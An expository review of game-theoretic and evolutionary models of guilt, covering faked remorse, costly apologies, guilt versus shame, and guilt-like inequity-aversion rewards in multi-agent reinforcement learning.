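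Visible preferences invite mimics, which appear to have a conscience and then cheat anyone who trusts them. In the worked example, an unemotional trustee that learned to pass as guilt-prone 40% of the time, instead of 20%, would earn 0.8, as much as a guilt-prone trustee. The example fixes the signal's accuracy, but the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have objected that signals of emotion also evolve, so a modeller can't simply assume that mimicry is impossible.

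*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) takes up this objection. Earlier work had varied how well agents could see each other's preferences and confirmed that this decisively affects which preferences evolve, but the modellers set the visibility themselves. Heller and Mohlin let it evolve. Each agent has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness more. A more sophisticated agent has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated one. If it succeeds, it sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both agents see each other's preferences perfectly.

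For mutual cooperation in the donation game, their stability condition becomes

$$c \le \min_{n} \frac{k_n}{d_n}$$

where c is the gain from defecting, k_n is the cost of sophistication at level n, and d_n is the chance that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level. Heller and Mohlin call the right-hand side the effective cost of deception. With c = 1, a mimic that pays 0.3 and succeeds a quarter of the time has an effective cost of 1.2, so it can't invade. If it succeeds half the time, the effective cost is 0.6 and it can.

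In the stable population they construct, nobody deceives anyone and everyone has the lowest level of sophistication. Its members have a conditional conscience. They are willing to cooperate with cooperators but prefer to punish anyone else. This preference protects them from open defectors, and the cost of deception protects them from hidden ones.

Universal defection isn't stable in this model because of what Robson called a secret handshake. A few mutants can defect against everyone else but recognise each other and cooperate, and so earn more than the defectors around them. This depends on equally sophisticated agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly, and Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that their assumption about observability is critical. When deception is too easy for cooperation to be stable, no other state of this game is stable either, so their analysis doesn't show how much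 cooperation would remain in a population with many capable mimics.

### Doing without visible guilt

Selective matching can replace visibility. Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. In a single round of the donation game, guilt-prone agents then earn ab − c more than unemotional agents, whatever the shares of the two types. They do better when

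$$a > \frac{c}{b}$$

which is 1/2 with the standard numbers. Nobody has to see anything for this to work. Heller and Mohlin cite Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, and Theodore Bergstrom, for the result that preferences at odds with material self-interest can evolve in this way even when they are completely unobservable.

If guilt-prone agents find each other by choosing partners, they need to recognise each other, and mimics are again a problem. Selective matching can replace visible guilt only when something else produces it, such as living near relatives or copying neighbours. The clusters on Cimpeanu and colleagues' networks, for example, form through copying.

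Trustworthy agents may also gain from what they believe about other people. In *Trust, Introspection, and Market Participation* (Adriani and Sonderegger, 2009), people judge others partly by looking at themselves. Trustworthy people are therefore more optimistic and less afraid to trade, and in some cases the extra trade makes up for the profitable betrayals they forgo.

Optimism can replace visibility, but only if trade is valuable enough and cheats are already fairly rare. The payoffs in the worked example are too small. If guilt-prone agents trust everyone, unemotional agents trust nobody, and each agent plays both roles once, guilt-prone agents average 3x − 1 and unemotional agents average 2x, where x is the guilt-prone share of the population. Guilt-prone agents therefore earn less unless they are the whole population. If honoured trust gave the truster 2 instead of 1, they would earn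 more whenever they made up more than half of the population.

Punishment can also support trade. *On the co-evolution of retribution and trustworthiness* (Güth, Kliemt and colleagues, 2007) gives some players intrinsic motives to punish betrayal and to be trustworthy. Players know their own type and the shares of the other types in the population, and both motives support trade. Because the punishment responds to what a trustee has done, the punisher doesn't need to detect a conscience beforehand.

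Real markets may use several of these mechanisms at once. Güth and Kliemt (2004) compared their model of trust in large trading systems with eBay, and argued that the company relied more on community feeling and intrinsic motivation than on incentives such as reputation scores. Repeated dealings can make a conscience less valuable. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg point out that if partners can continue or end a profitable relationship, even untrustworthy agents have a reason to behave well, and there is less to gain from finding out who would feel guilty.

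## Faked remorse and what makes an apology credible

If showing remorse restores cooperation, an agent can cheat, apologise and cheat again. Suppose a match lasts 20 rounds and one player forgives every apology. An honest partner earns 1 a round, or 20 in all. A mimic that cheats and apologises in every round earns 40, and the forgiving player loses 20. Once mimics are common, an apology is no longer evidence that the sender will cooperate in the next round, so agents do better to ignore it.

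O'Connor illustrates the possible remedies with a story about a cupcake factory. Bob works for Allison for one cupcake a day. He steals an extra one, apologizes and offers to clean the whole factory. The cleaning is worth the effort if he plans to work there honestly for years, but not if he plans to steal again tomorrow, which would gain him only one more cupcake. Allison can therefore trust an apology that takes enough effort. She could also trust one that takes no effort if she could tell whether Bob really felt guilty. If she can tell only some of the time, cleaning one floor might be enough.

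### A model with mistakes and mimics

Rosenstock and O’Connor put these remedies into a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round the match continues with probability n, and each agent makes the opposite of its intended move with probability α, which is 1% in the main results. Five strategies compete:

| Strategy | Intended move | After its own defection | After its partner's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
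| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | Does nothing | Ignores it |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | Does nothing | Ignores it |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates at first | Does nothing | Defects for the rest of the match |
| Guilt-prone agent | Cooperates at first | Apologises | Forgives if it believes an apology, otherwise acts as a grim trigger |
| Mimic ("faker" in the paper) | Always defects | Apologises | Ignores it |

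An apology lowers the offender's payoff by γ and gives the victim nothing, like the guilt cost in the model of Pereira and colleagues. Partners always believe a guilt-prone agent's apologies, but they believe each of a mimic's apologies only with probability p. If a guilt-prone partner disbelieves one apology, the mimic has no further chance with that partner for the rest of the match.

The guilt-prone strategy combines apologising with forgiving, although an agent could easily do one without the other. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare the strategy to Robson's secret handshake and leave open how the two behaviours became linked.

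The next table shows each strategy's total payoff from a match against a guilt-prone partner in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Matches last 20 rounds on average, and partners believe 95% of mimics' apologies.

| Strategy | Free apologies | Apologies cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-prone agent | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Mimic | 20.4 | 12.5 |
| Grim trigger | about 15 | about 15 |
| Unconditional cooperator | about 14 | about 14 |
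| Unconditional defector | about 2 | about 2 |

Unconditional cooperators undermined guilt in the models without errors, but here they do much worse than guilt-prone agents. This is because they never apologise for their mistakes and their guilt-prone partners never forgive them.

This protection depends on which strategies the model includes. A cooperator that apologised for its own mistakes and forgave everyone else's would earn exactly as much among guilt-prone agents as they do. Such cooperators could spread by chance, and defectors could then exploit them.

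Rosenstock and O'Connor ask when guilt-proneness is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with another strategy can't invade. This holds if guilt-prone agents earn more from each other than the newcomers earn from them. For apology costs up to 1, guilt-proneness is stable against cooperators, defectors and grim triggers once matches last a little over two rounds on average. Unconditional defection is always stable, the grim trigger is stable as long as apologies aren't free, and unconditional cooperation is never stable. Mimics aren't stable if apologies cost anything, because defectors treat each other just as badly without the cost of apologizing. But mimics can destroy a guilt-prone population before defectors replace them.

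### How much an apology has to cost

The payoff formulas in Rosenstock and O'Connor's appendix reduce to a short condition for keeping mimics out. After any round, a mimic's partner keeps cooperating if it believed the mimic's apology, or if the mimic cooperated by accident and so had no need to apologise. The chance of this is q = p(1 − α) + α. A match lasts 1/(1 − n) rounds on average, and the partner therefore intends to cooperate in an average of 1/(1 − nq) of them.

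The mimic gains b in each round that its partner cooperates, and loses γ in every round. Two guilt-prone agents gain b − c from each other throughout. Errors shrink the differences between these amounts in the same proportion, so they affect the comparison only through q. Guilt-prone agents keep mimics out when

$$\gamma > \frac{b(1-n)}{1-nq} - (b-c)$$

If partners believe every apology, q is 1 and the condition becomes γ > c, the same minimum that kept non-adaptive agents out under social guilt. The length of the match doesn't matter, because the mimic loses payoff by apologizing every time it gains from cheating.

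If apologies are free, guilt-prone agents have to rely on detecting fake ones. When cooperating takes c = 1 from an agent's payoff and adds b = 2 to its partner's, a mimic earns twice as much per round as an honest agent while its partner believes it, and almost nothing afterwards. Guilt-proneness is then stable if the partner cooperates with the mimic in fewer than half of the rounds. This requires p, the probability that the partner believes a fake apology in a given round, to be below about 95% in matches that average 20 rounds, 89% in matches that average ten, and 75% in matches that average five.

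A 20-round match without errors shows how the two defences work together. If partners believe every apology, a cost of 0.5 per apology leaves a mimic with 40 − 10 = 30, compared with the honest agent's 20. A cost of 1.1 leaves it with 18, so it can't invade. If partners see through one apology in 20, the mimic can exploit its partner for about ten rounds on average before it fails, and earns 20.5 before the cost of apologising. It apologises 20 times, so a cost of 0.03 per apology brings its payoff below 20. If partners see through one apology in ten, the mimic earns only 13.8 even when apologies are free.

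The condition gives these minimum costs at an error rate of 1%:

| Fake apologies that partners believe | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long match, even weak detection greatly lowers the minimum cost of a credible apology, because a mimic has to pass the test again after every cheat. The error rate has little effect. With 20 rounds and p = 95%, raising the error rate from 1% to 10% increases the minimum cost from 0.03 to 0.08.

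These figures are slightly too favourable to guilt, because the mimics go on making apologies after their partners have stopped believing them. A shrewder mimic would stop. Each cheat gains it c at once and costs it γ, and with probability 1 − p it also forfeits the rest of the cooperation, which an honest agent would value at b − c for each of the n/(1 − n) rounds still expected. It does better to be honest if

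$$\gamma + (1-p)\,\frac{n}{1-n}\,(b-c) > c$$

In a 20-round match, there are 19 more rounds to lose, so each percentage point of detection lowers the apology cost needed to stop this mimic by 0.19. At p = 99%, the required cost is 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the mimic that keeps apologising in vain.

### Hard to fake, costly, or costly only to cheats

People often confuse signals that are painful to send with signals that are hard to fake. The forum post *Guilt*, for example, describes an attorney who whips himself in public to prove his remorse, and calls this an "unfakeable signal". A dishonest attorney could whip herself just as well, but she refrains because doing it after every swindle would hurt more than swindling is worth. The whipping would therefore stop working as a signal if she found a sufficiently profitable swindle.

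The difference is easier to see with an agent that cheats less blatantly than Rosenstock and O'Connor's mimics. Suppose it alternates between cooperating and cheating, and apologises after every cheat. Over 20 rounds with a partner that always forgives, it earns 10 from cooperating and 20 from cheating, or 30 in all.

If a display of remorse is hard to fake, an agent that fakes it risks losing future cooperation. The alternating agent makes only ten apologies where a constant cheat makes 20, so it tends to go undetected for longer. It also gains less from cheating, and the two effects cancel at the break-even point, so both agents do worse than an honest one if partners detect more than one fake apology in 19. At 10% detection, the alternating agent earns about 15 and the constant cheat about 14. The risk of detection is a weak deterrent near the end of a relationship, when the agent has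 little future cooperation to lose.

A display that deducts the same amount from every agent's payoff works by making each cheat unprofitable. At γ = 1.1, the alternating agent loses 11 through its ten apologies and finishes with 19. An honest agent that slips in 1% of rounds loses only 0.22 on average over the match. Nobody has to judge sincerity, and cheating less often doesn't make it profitable. But the deduction has to exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating occasionally gained the agent 5 instead of the usual 1, it could cheat only in those rounds and still profit after losing 1.1 each time.

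Honest agents would do best with a display of remorse that lowered only insincere agents' payoffs. Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated displays that lowered mimics' payoffs more than those of guilt-prone agents, with p fixed at 95%. Guilt-prone agents lost nothing in one set of runs and 0.2 in another. In both, guilt evolved more often as the mimics' loss increased. If only cheats had to lose 1.1, the alternating agent would again finish with 19, and an honest agent would lose nothing by apologizing.

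Someone has to decide which apologisers must give up more. Rosenstock and O'Connor suggest that group members who can partly read emotions might demand more from people who don't seem genuine. This extra demand depends on detection, so it isn't a separate defence against a mimic that nobody can detect.

A partner could also judge an apology by the agent's record. The alternating agent apologises every second round, while an honest agent apologises about once in 100. A partner that refused the third apology in any ten rounds would catch the alternating agent in round six. It would wrongly refuse an honest agent in about one of every 9,000 ten-round stretches. None of the strategies in the model keeps such a record, although software agents easily could.

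### How often guilt takes over

Stability shows only that an established population can resist a few mimics. To find out how easily guilt becomes established, Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations for each combination of γ and p, starting each with random proportions of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and mimics. They ran each population under the replicator dynamics until it was clearly heading for all guilt-prone agents or all defectors. The share of starting points from which a strategy wins is the size of its basin of attraction.

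In matches of 20 rounds with an error rate of 1%, guilt won more often when partners believed fewer fake apologies. The effect of cost also depended on how many they believed. Among the costs tested, which ranged from 0.005 to 1, guilt won most often at 0.4 when partners believed 95% of fake apologies, and at 0.2 when they believed 90%. When they believed less than 90%, every increase in cost made guilt less likely to win.

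These best costs are much higher than stability requires, which is 0.03 at p = 95% and nothing at 90%. A random starting population contains many mimics, and a barely sufficient cost protects guilt-prone agents only against a few. The payoff formulas give the share of guilt-prone agents needed to win a contest against one other strategy, here at p = 95%:

| Apology cost | Share needed against mimics | Share needed against unconditional defectors |
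|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 48% |

A higher cost helps guilt-prone agents beat mimics but makes it harder for them to beat defectors, so an intermediate cost works best when both are present. Against defectors alone, guilt-prone agents would win from 90% of starting points at a cost of 0.05, but from only about half at 0.8.

Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone agents defect by mistake only once in 100 rounds, but they apologise after every defection, including deliberate retaliation. Against an unconditional defector, they apologise in nearly every round and lose γ each time, so the size of γ matters a lot. At γ = 0.4, they finish such a match on about −8.3, while an agent that apologised only for its mistakes would finish on about −0.8. If guilt-prone agents didn't apologise for retaliating, they would need to make up only about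 5% of the population to beat defectors.

Because this is again private guilt, the finding that apology costs hinder the spread of guilt depends largely on a modelling choice that few people would accept as a description of guilt. If guilt followed only unprovoked defection, I would expect higher costs to hinder it much less, but only new simulations with all the strategies present could confirm this.

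The same choice may explain the effect of grim triggers, which retaliate without apologising. When apologising reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, adding grim triggers to the population helped guilt-prone agents, because grim triggers hurt defectors and mimics more than they hurt guilt-prone agents. When apologising reduced the payoff more, grim triggers did so well that guilt-prone agents won less often.

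Longer matches generally made guilt more likely to evolve, and small changes in the error rate made little difference. The results also don't seem to depend on pairing agents with a partner that never forgives. O'Connor (2016), in *The Evolution of Guilt*, also looked at tit-for-tat, and Rosenstock and O'Connor report that her results were similar to theirs for the grim trigger.

### How well people detect false remorse

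Rosenstock and O'Connor let mimics succeed some of the time because guilt, unlike fear or anger, has no typical facial expression or posture, so people can fake it at least to some extent.

Faked remorse may show in facial expressions. UBC Okanagan reports on a study by Leanne ten Brinke in which 31 Canadian undergraduates described real wrongs they had committed, with either genuine or fabricated remorse. The researchers coded the students' facial expressions across nearly 300,000 frames of video. Students faking remorse showed a wider range of emotions. They also tended to go straight from a negative emotion to another emotion, while genuinely remorseful students more often returned to a neutral expression.

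The study gives some support to the assumption that partners can detect mimics, but it doesn't give a value for p. A partner sees an apology once, at normal speed, and may not notice what trained coders find frame by frame. The study also concerned feelings about past acts, while partners in the model need to know what the offender will do next, and people who are truly sorry sometimes offend again.

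In the model, every fake apology has the same chance of being detected, and detecting one in 20 is nearly enough to keep mimics out in a 20-round match. Suppose instead that one mimic in 20 is always caught and the other 19 fool everyone every time. Partners still believe 95% of mimics' first apologies, but the successful mimics earn 40 when apologies have no cost. Selection would favour them, and only an apology cost above c would keep them out. An experiment that reported only an average detection rate couldn't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to test whether the same people escape detection repeatedly.

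The model also assumes that partners never doubt a sincere apology. Mistaken doubts may do less harm than expected if honest agents rarely need to apologise. Suppose apologies are free, and partners cannot read emotions and refuse one apology in ten at random. At an error rate of 1%, honest agents still earn about 19 from each other over 20 rounds, while a mimic earns about 14 from them. The mimic does worse because it has to apologise much more often.

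At an error rate of 10%, honest agents and mimics earn about the same, and partners would need some ability to tell sincere apologies from false ones. Random refusal is also unlikely to last, because in a population of honest agents, a partner that refuses an apology gives up years of cooperation for nothing. More forgiving agents would replace it, and mimics could then return.

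## What the models explain about the emotion itself

Guilt-prone agents can compete successfully with cheats and mimics, but this doesn't yet explain why people feel guilt. Explaining that would take a further argument linking the agents' rule of behaviour to the emotion.

### From behaviour to emotion

O’Connor supplies that argument. It has four premises:

1. Guilt causes particular behaviours in people, such as resisting the temptation to cheat, apologising and making amends.
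2. In certain circumstances, those behaviours leave the individual better off.
3. Early humans lived in those circumstances.
4. When selection favours a behaviour, it also favours an emotion that causes it.

O’Connor concludes that guilt benefits the individual, other things being equal, if any of these conditions holds: people reciprocate, punish, mostly cooperate, deal repeatedly with the same partners, or can partly read each other's emotions. Many of these conditions held in early human groups, which O’Connor considers suggestive but no more.

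The evidence that guilt causes the behaviours comes from psychology, and much of it is correlational. Deem and Ramsey report in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) that guilt-prone people commit fewer offences and make more amends, but a strict upbringing might produce both the guilt and the good conduct. Experiments that induce guilt, like Ketelaar and Au's, are better evidence of causation.

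Whether the behaviours benefit an agent depends on numbers that the modeller chooses. In the stag hunt, another game that O'Connor uses, two hunters who go after a stag together get 3 each, a hunter who goes after a hare always gets 2, and one who hunts a stag alone gets 0. If guilt makes a hunter keep a promise to hunt stag, and a share p of partners also hunt stag, the hunter gets 3p on average, so guilt helps only when p is above two-thirds. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 2, guilt helps when p is above one-third. The threshold changes with the payoffs, but as long as they stay in this order, guilt helps once enough partners hunt stag.

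Some of the results on self-punishment are much more fragile. In the ten-round, well-mixed model, for example, social guilt was the most common strategy only when γ was slightly above c. None of the models uses a value of γ estimated from human data. A modeller who picks a value because guilt survives there has shown only that guilt could evolve, not that it did.

The premise about early humans is hard to check because little evidence survives. O'Connor worries that researchers fill the gaps with the beliefs of their own culture. She values models partly because they can rule out explanations that seemed coherent. For example, John Maynard Smith's 1964 model helped refute an influential account of how altruism evolved through competition between groups.

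I think the weakest premise is that selection favours the emotion, since other motives could cause the same behaviour. O'Connor therefore proposes a method that starts from psychology: choose a trait, find out what behaviour it causes, model how that behaviour could evolve, then go back to the evidence and revise. For instance, because guilt has no typical facial expression, O'Connor doesn't treat it as purely a signal of good intentions and gives more weight to costly apology. The method can explain a trait that psychologists have already described, but it is much worse at predicting one they haven't, and nobody could have derived guilt from the prisoner's dilemma alone.

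The models can't show which motive produces a behaviour. Someone who repays a cheated partner may feel guilty, fear retaliation, pity the partner or have calculated that repayment is in their own interest. Selection would favour guilt over these other motives only if it worked more reliably or harmed its bearer less, and the models don't compare them.

In *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, Ramsey and Deem make a similar point against several earlier theories. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Scott James hold that guilt evolved as an internal punishment that deters people from cheating. Ramsey and Deem object that fear and sympathy already deterred cheating, so it is unclear why selection would add a complex and painful new emotion for the same purpose. They see a related problem with Frank's idea that guilt earns people a good reputation. Neighbours can see that someone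 cooperates, but not whether guilt or sympathy is the reason, so a good reputation rewards cooperation from any motive.

### Does guilt benefit the individual or the group?

Deem and Ramsey doubt that guilt always benefits the person who feels it, and want researchers to take group selection seriously. Under group selection, a trait that harms its bearers within each group can still spread because groups that have it outdo groups that lack it. Darwin explained bravery this way. Brave warriors may die young, but groups with more of them conquer the others.

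Their evidence includes the psychological suffering that accompanies guilt and guilt's tendency to make people confess. They also note that mock jurors are more likely to convict a defendant who shows guilt, but that convicted defendants who show it tend to get lighter sentences. Whether showing guilt helps a defendant therefore depends on how strong the case against them is.

For example, suppose that showing guilt cuts a ten-year sentence to seven. If the police caught the defendant in the act, showing guilt might raise the chance of conviction only from 95% to 97%, so the expected sentence falls from 9.5 years to 6.8. If there is little evidence, it might raise the chance from 20% to 50%, so the expected sentence rises from 2 years to 3.5. A calculating defendant would show guilt only in the first case. Psychopaths, who feel little or no guilt, may be able to make this choice. They are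 more likely than other prisoners to reoffend, yet they are better at winning conditional release.

Deem and Ramsey think that knowing when guilt arose could help settle whether it evolved through individual or group selection. If it arose before our ancestors could keep track of reputations, people who exploited others risked little, so guilt would have harmed the individuals who felt it and probably spread through group selection. If it arose later, individual selection is a reasonable explanation.

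An individual can benefit from guilt even without reputations. Reciprocity between two partners is enough, and for that the victim only has to remember what happened. A few other species reciprocate this way, and O'Connor gives the vampire bat as the famous example. Guilt could therefore be very old and still have spread because it benefited individuals.

In O'Connor's models, some of the disadvantages of guilt that Deem and Ramsey describe make an apology credible. This explanation applies only to disadvantages that the victim can see. It doesn't explain why guilt would lead to depression, or why anyone would confess to a wrong that nobody had noticed.

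The two sides are fairly close, however. Deem and Ramsey think game theory could complement their approach, and O'Connor presents the models as supplementing philosophers' work on guilt. O'Connor leaves out group benefits but calls them a promising subject for modelling.

### Why others forgive

Other people can exploit or punish a person who confesses. In their later paper, Ramsey and Deem set group selection aside and ask why early humans would have forgiven instead. They answer that empathy came before guilt. Onlookers who see a guilty person's distress feel distress too, and they can relieve their own by relieving the offender's. Empathy also reduces anger. Onlookers therefore punish less and let the offender back into the group, even if they care only about their own discomfort.

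Empathy must have existed before guilt if it helped guilt to evolve. Ramsey and Deem point out that simple forms of empathy occur in many animals, whereas guilt seems to need the ability to recognise norms and judge one's own actions by them.

They also think that empathy fills a gap in the game models, where guilt fails if it lowers an agent's payoff too much, but nothing specifies what keeps that loss small. I'm not convinced that the models need empathy. Victims in the apology models already had a selfish reason to forgive, and apologies that sacrificed too much payoff died out without any empathy. Empathy is more useful for explaining why people forgive, since few of them calculate the value of future rounds.

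People can exploit others by faking guilt, because a convincing show of distress can move people whether or not it is real. Ramsey and Deem reply that confessing and making amends are burdensome, and that someone who feels guilty is more likely to go through with them than someone who is pretending. People in a small community would also share information about repeat offenders, which is harder in a large prison system. This makes faking less rewarding, but it doesn't show that guilt is an adaptation (a trait that spread because of the advantage it gave). Ramsey and Deem acknowledge that they assume it is one.

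### Guilt or shame?

Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, objects that the models' account of guilt would fit shame just as well. Psychologists have commonly described guilt as feeling bad about an act, which leads people to make amends, and shame as feeling bad about oneself, which leads them to withdraw or lash out. Much of the evidence for this contrast comes from a questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect. It typically pairs guilt with helpful reactions and shame with harmful ones, so the contrast is partly built into the test. Studies that use other measures find much more overlap, and some suggest that shame is more helpful than guilt.

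The courtroom evidence has the same weakness. In the mock trials, "remorse" could mean an apology, or it could mean downcast eyes and sobbing, which look more like shame.

Kurth also argues against Ramsey and Deem from the order in which the emotions evolved. Shame probably developed from the submissive displays animals use to appease a dominant rival, and it seems to have appeared after empathy but before guilt. If empathy had already made shame an effective way to regain acceptance, it is unclear why selection would produce a second painful emotion to serve largely the same function. Part of the evidence for this order is that children experience shame before guilt, but childhood development is a weak guide to the order in which emotions evolved.

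Kurth suggests that guilt is a product of culture. In this account, gossip and public criticism no longer kept occasional offenders in line as small communities grew into large societies. Guilt helped because it led offenders to make amends, and people were already ready to take back those who did. Kurth adds that guilt lacks a distinctive expression and clear precursors in other primates, two usual marks of an evolved emotion. The missing expression seems to me a poor argument for a cultural origin. If guilt works by making people repair the damage, others can see the repair, and no distinctive expression is needed.

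Sznycer (2019) takes the opposite view, that shame and guilt are distinct adaptations with different functions. The models of self-punishment can't settle this disagreement, because they would be the same if γ stood for the pain of shame. A model can distinguish the two emotions only if it includes a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

### A simulation of hiding and making amends

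Shen (2018), in *The evolution of shame and guilt*, models both. Agents in a group play the donation game with randomly chosen partners, whom they recognise when they meet again. Each agent has 200 interactions. Three of the ten strategies are versions of tit-for-tat that sometimes cheat by mistake and know that they have done so:

| Strategy | What it does after cheating someone by mistake |
|---|---|
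| Shame-driven hiding | Avoids the victim and plays with someone else; defects if it has nobody left to turn to |
| Shame-driven denying | Defects when it meets the victim again |
| Guilt-driven amending | Cooperates when it meets the victim again, and doesn't hit back if the victim retaliates |

An example with b = 1 and c = 0.25, one of Shen's settings, shows why hiding does well. It covers an offender and its victim in the round with the mistake and one more round. If the offender hides, both are assumed to find cooperative partners for the second round.

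| | Offender earns | Victim earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mistake, then hiding | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Mistake, then amending | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A hider keeps the gain from cheating and escapes retaliation. An amending agent gives the gain back by cooperating while its victim defects.

Shen tested every pair of strategies under 48 combinations of cooperation cost (c), group size and error rate, varying the proportions of the two strategies in the group. One strategy dominates another if it earns more whatever the proportions. Hiding could dominate the other strategies in more than half of the combinations. It dominated more often than any other strategy at c = 0.25 and c = 0.5, while unconditional defection did so at c = 0.75. Amending never ranked higher than fourth.

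Group size matters because it determines how often the same two agents meet. In a group of n agents with T interactions each, a pair meets roughly T/n times. An unconditional defector gains b from a reciprocating partner once, while a cooperator gains b − c at every meeting. Cooperation can therefore last only if

$$\frac{b}{b-c} < \frac{T}{n}$$

At c = 0.75, the left side is 4, so cooperation fails once the group reaches 50.

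Shen also compared groups in which everyone used the same strategy, at c = 0.25. In groups of 10 and 20, amending gave the highest average payoff at every error rate. Its payoff was slightly higher than that of hiding in groups of 50 and slightly lower in groups of 100. Denying always gave the lowest payoff of the three.

The table above implies that hiding is better in groups of any size, so its failure in small groups must mean that agents there cannot keep hiding. With a 20% error rate, an agent makes about 40 mistakes and soon has no partners left whom it hasn't wronged. At 1% it makes only about two, so the reason may instead be that victims can still meet the hider when it is their turn to find a partner.

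Shen acknowledges that hiding has an unfair advantage, because the program gives hiders a new partner whenever they avoid a victim. They lose contacts but no interactions. If they lost those interactions too, a hider in a group of ten who made a mistake halfway through would miss about 11 of its roughly 22 meetings with the victim. Those meetings are worth 0.75 each, or more than 8 in all, while an offender who makes amends gives up only 0.75. In a group of 100, a hider would miss only about one meeting, so hiding would still be a reasonable choice. Hiding's success within groups therefore depends heavily on how easily an offender can replace the partners it has wronged.

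Shen concludes that shame is better for individuals and guilt is better when groups compete, but the simulated groups never compete. Agents that hide could still spread within a group of agents that make amends, so competition between groups would have to be strong enough to outweigh the hiders' advantage. Shen also assumes that shame makes people hide and guilt makes them repair the damage, a contrast that Kurth disputes.

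### Evidence beyond the models

Studies of other primates could help show when guilt evolved, if researchers can distinguish it from fear. In one study, subordinate male macaques mated while the dominant male was away and behaved submissively when he returned. The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks such behaviour may show the beginnings of guilt, while the anthropologist Christopher Boehm attributes it to fear of discovery and punishment. A better test would be whether an animal makes amends to a victim too weak to punish it. Empathy might also lead the animal to comfort the victim, so to show guilt it would have to do more for animals it had hurt than for those hurt by others.

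Researchers could test Kurth's proposal in small-scale societies. If guilt spread with the growth of large societies, it should be weak or hard to distinguish from shame in communities that have stayed small and had little contact with larger ones. Clear evidence of guilt in many such communities would count against the proposal. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't define guilt in advance as the helpful emotion.

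The models also suggest experiments on people. If guilt serves to repair relationships, people should make greater sacrifices for partners they expect to deal with for years. If Rosenstock and O'Connor are right about apology, people who apologise should need to sacrifice less when the victim can tell they are sincere. Positive results would support the idea that guilt repairs cooperation, but wouldn't show that it is biologically inherited. O'Connor notes that the same conditions could favour guilt if it spread through culture.

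Biology and culture may both have contributed to guilt. O'Connor points out that sociopaths seem to lack the normal capacity for guilt, which suggests a biological component, while what people feel guilty about varies with local norms. A reaction that people first learned can also become more innate over many generations (the Baldwin effect), so evidence that guilt depends on culture today doesn't rule out a biological history.

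The most direct evidence would concern survival and reproduction, because individual selection requires inherited differences in guilt-proneness that affect how many children people have. Researchers could compare guilt-prone people with others in the same community, and communities that have many guilt-prone members with those that have few. If guilt-prone people did worse than their neighbours but their communities did better, that would favour Deem and Ramsey's group explanation. Even then, researchers may learn little from family size in a modern society about which emotions helped people raise children in the distant past.

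## Guilt-like rewards in agents that learn

In the evolutionary models, an agent keeps its strategy until it mutates or copies another agent that earns more. An agent that uses reinforcement learning instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. Its designer can add an intrinsic reward, a term that doesn't come from the task. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes adding intrinsic rewards as a common way to get learning agents to cooperate.

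Guilt could die out in the evolutionary models, but it can't in these experiments, because learning agents stay in the population however little they earn. The agents subtract guilt from the reward they learn from, but researchers judge them by what they earn in the game. The experiments test whether guilt changes what agents learn, and whether the group earns more as a result.

### A penalty for being ahead

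Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for human players. If agent i earns r_i in a group of N agents, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

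The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind each of the others, and Hughes and colleagues loosely call this part envy. The second adds up how far it is ahead, and they call this part guilt. The envy weight α and the guilt weight β set how much each part matters. (Earlier sections used the same letters for the error rate and the intensity of selection.)

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. If two agents earn 10 and 2, the richer one loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to guilt and ends with 9.6, while the poorer one loses 5 × 8 = 40 to envy and ends with −38.

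A guilt weight (β) of 0.05 would not change an agent's choice in one round of the donation game. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 2 and its partner gets −1, so its utility is 2 − 3β, compared with 1 if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate only if β is above 1/3. Against a defector, it always prefers to defect, because cooperating would leave it with less than its partner. An agent with a large enough guilt weight is therefore a conditional cooperator, like the agents with Rawlsian values in Gaudou and colleagues' model.

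The small weight matters in longer games because of how Hughes and colleagues compare earnings. Agents in these games rarely earn anything at the same moment, so comparing rewards step by step would be meaningless. Each agent instead has a running total that fades over time:

$$e_j^t = \eta\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here r is the latest reward and η, a number slightly below 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. The envy and guilt terms compare these totals at every step, and every agent can see everyone's total.

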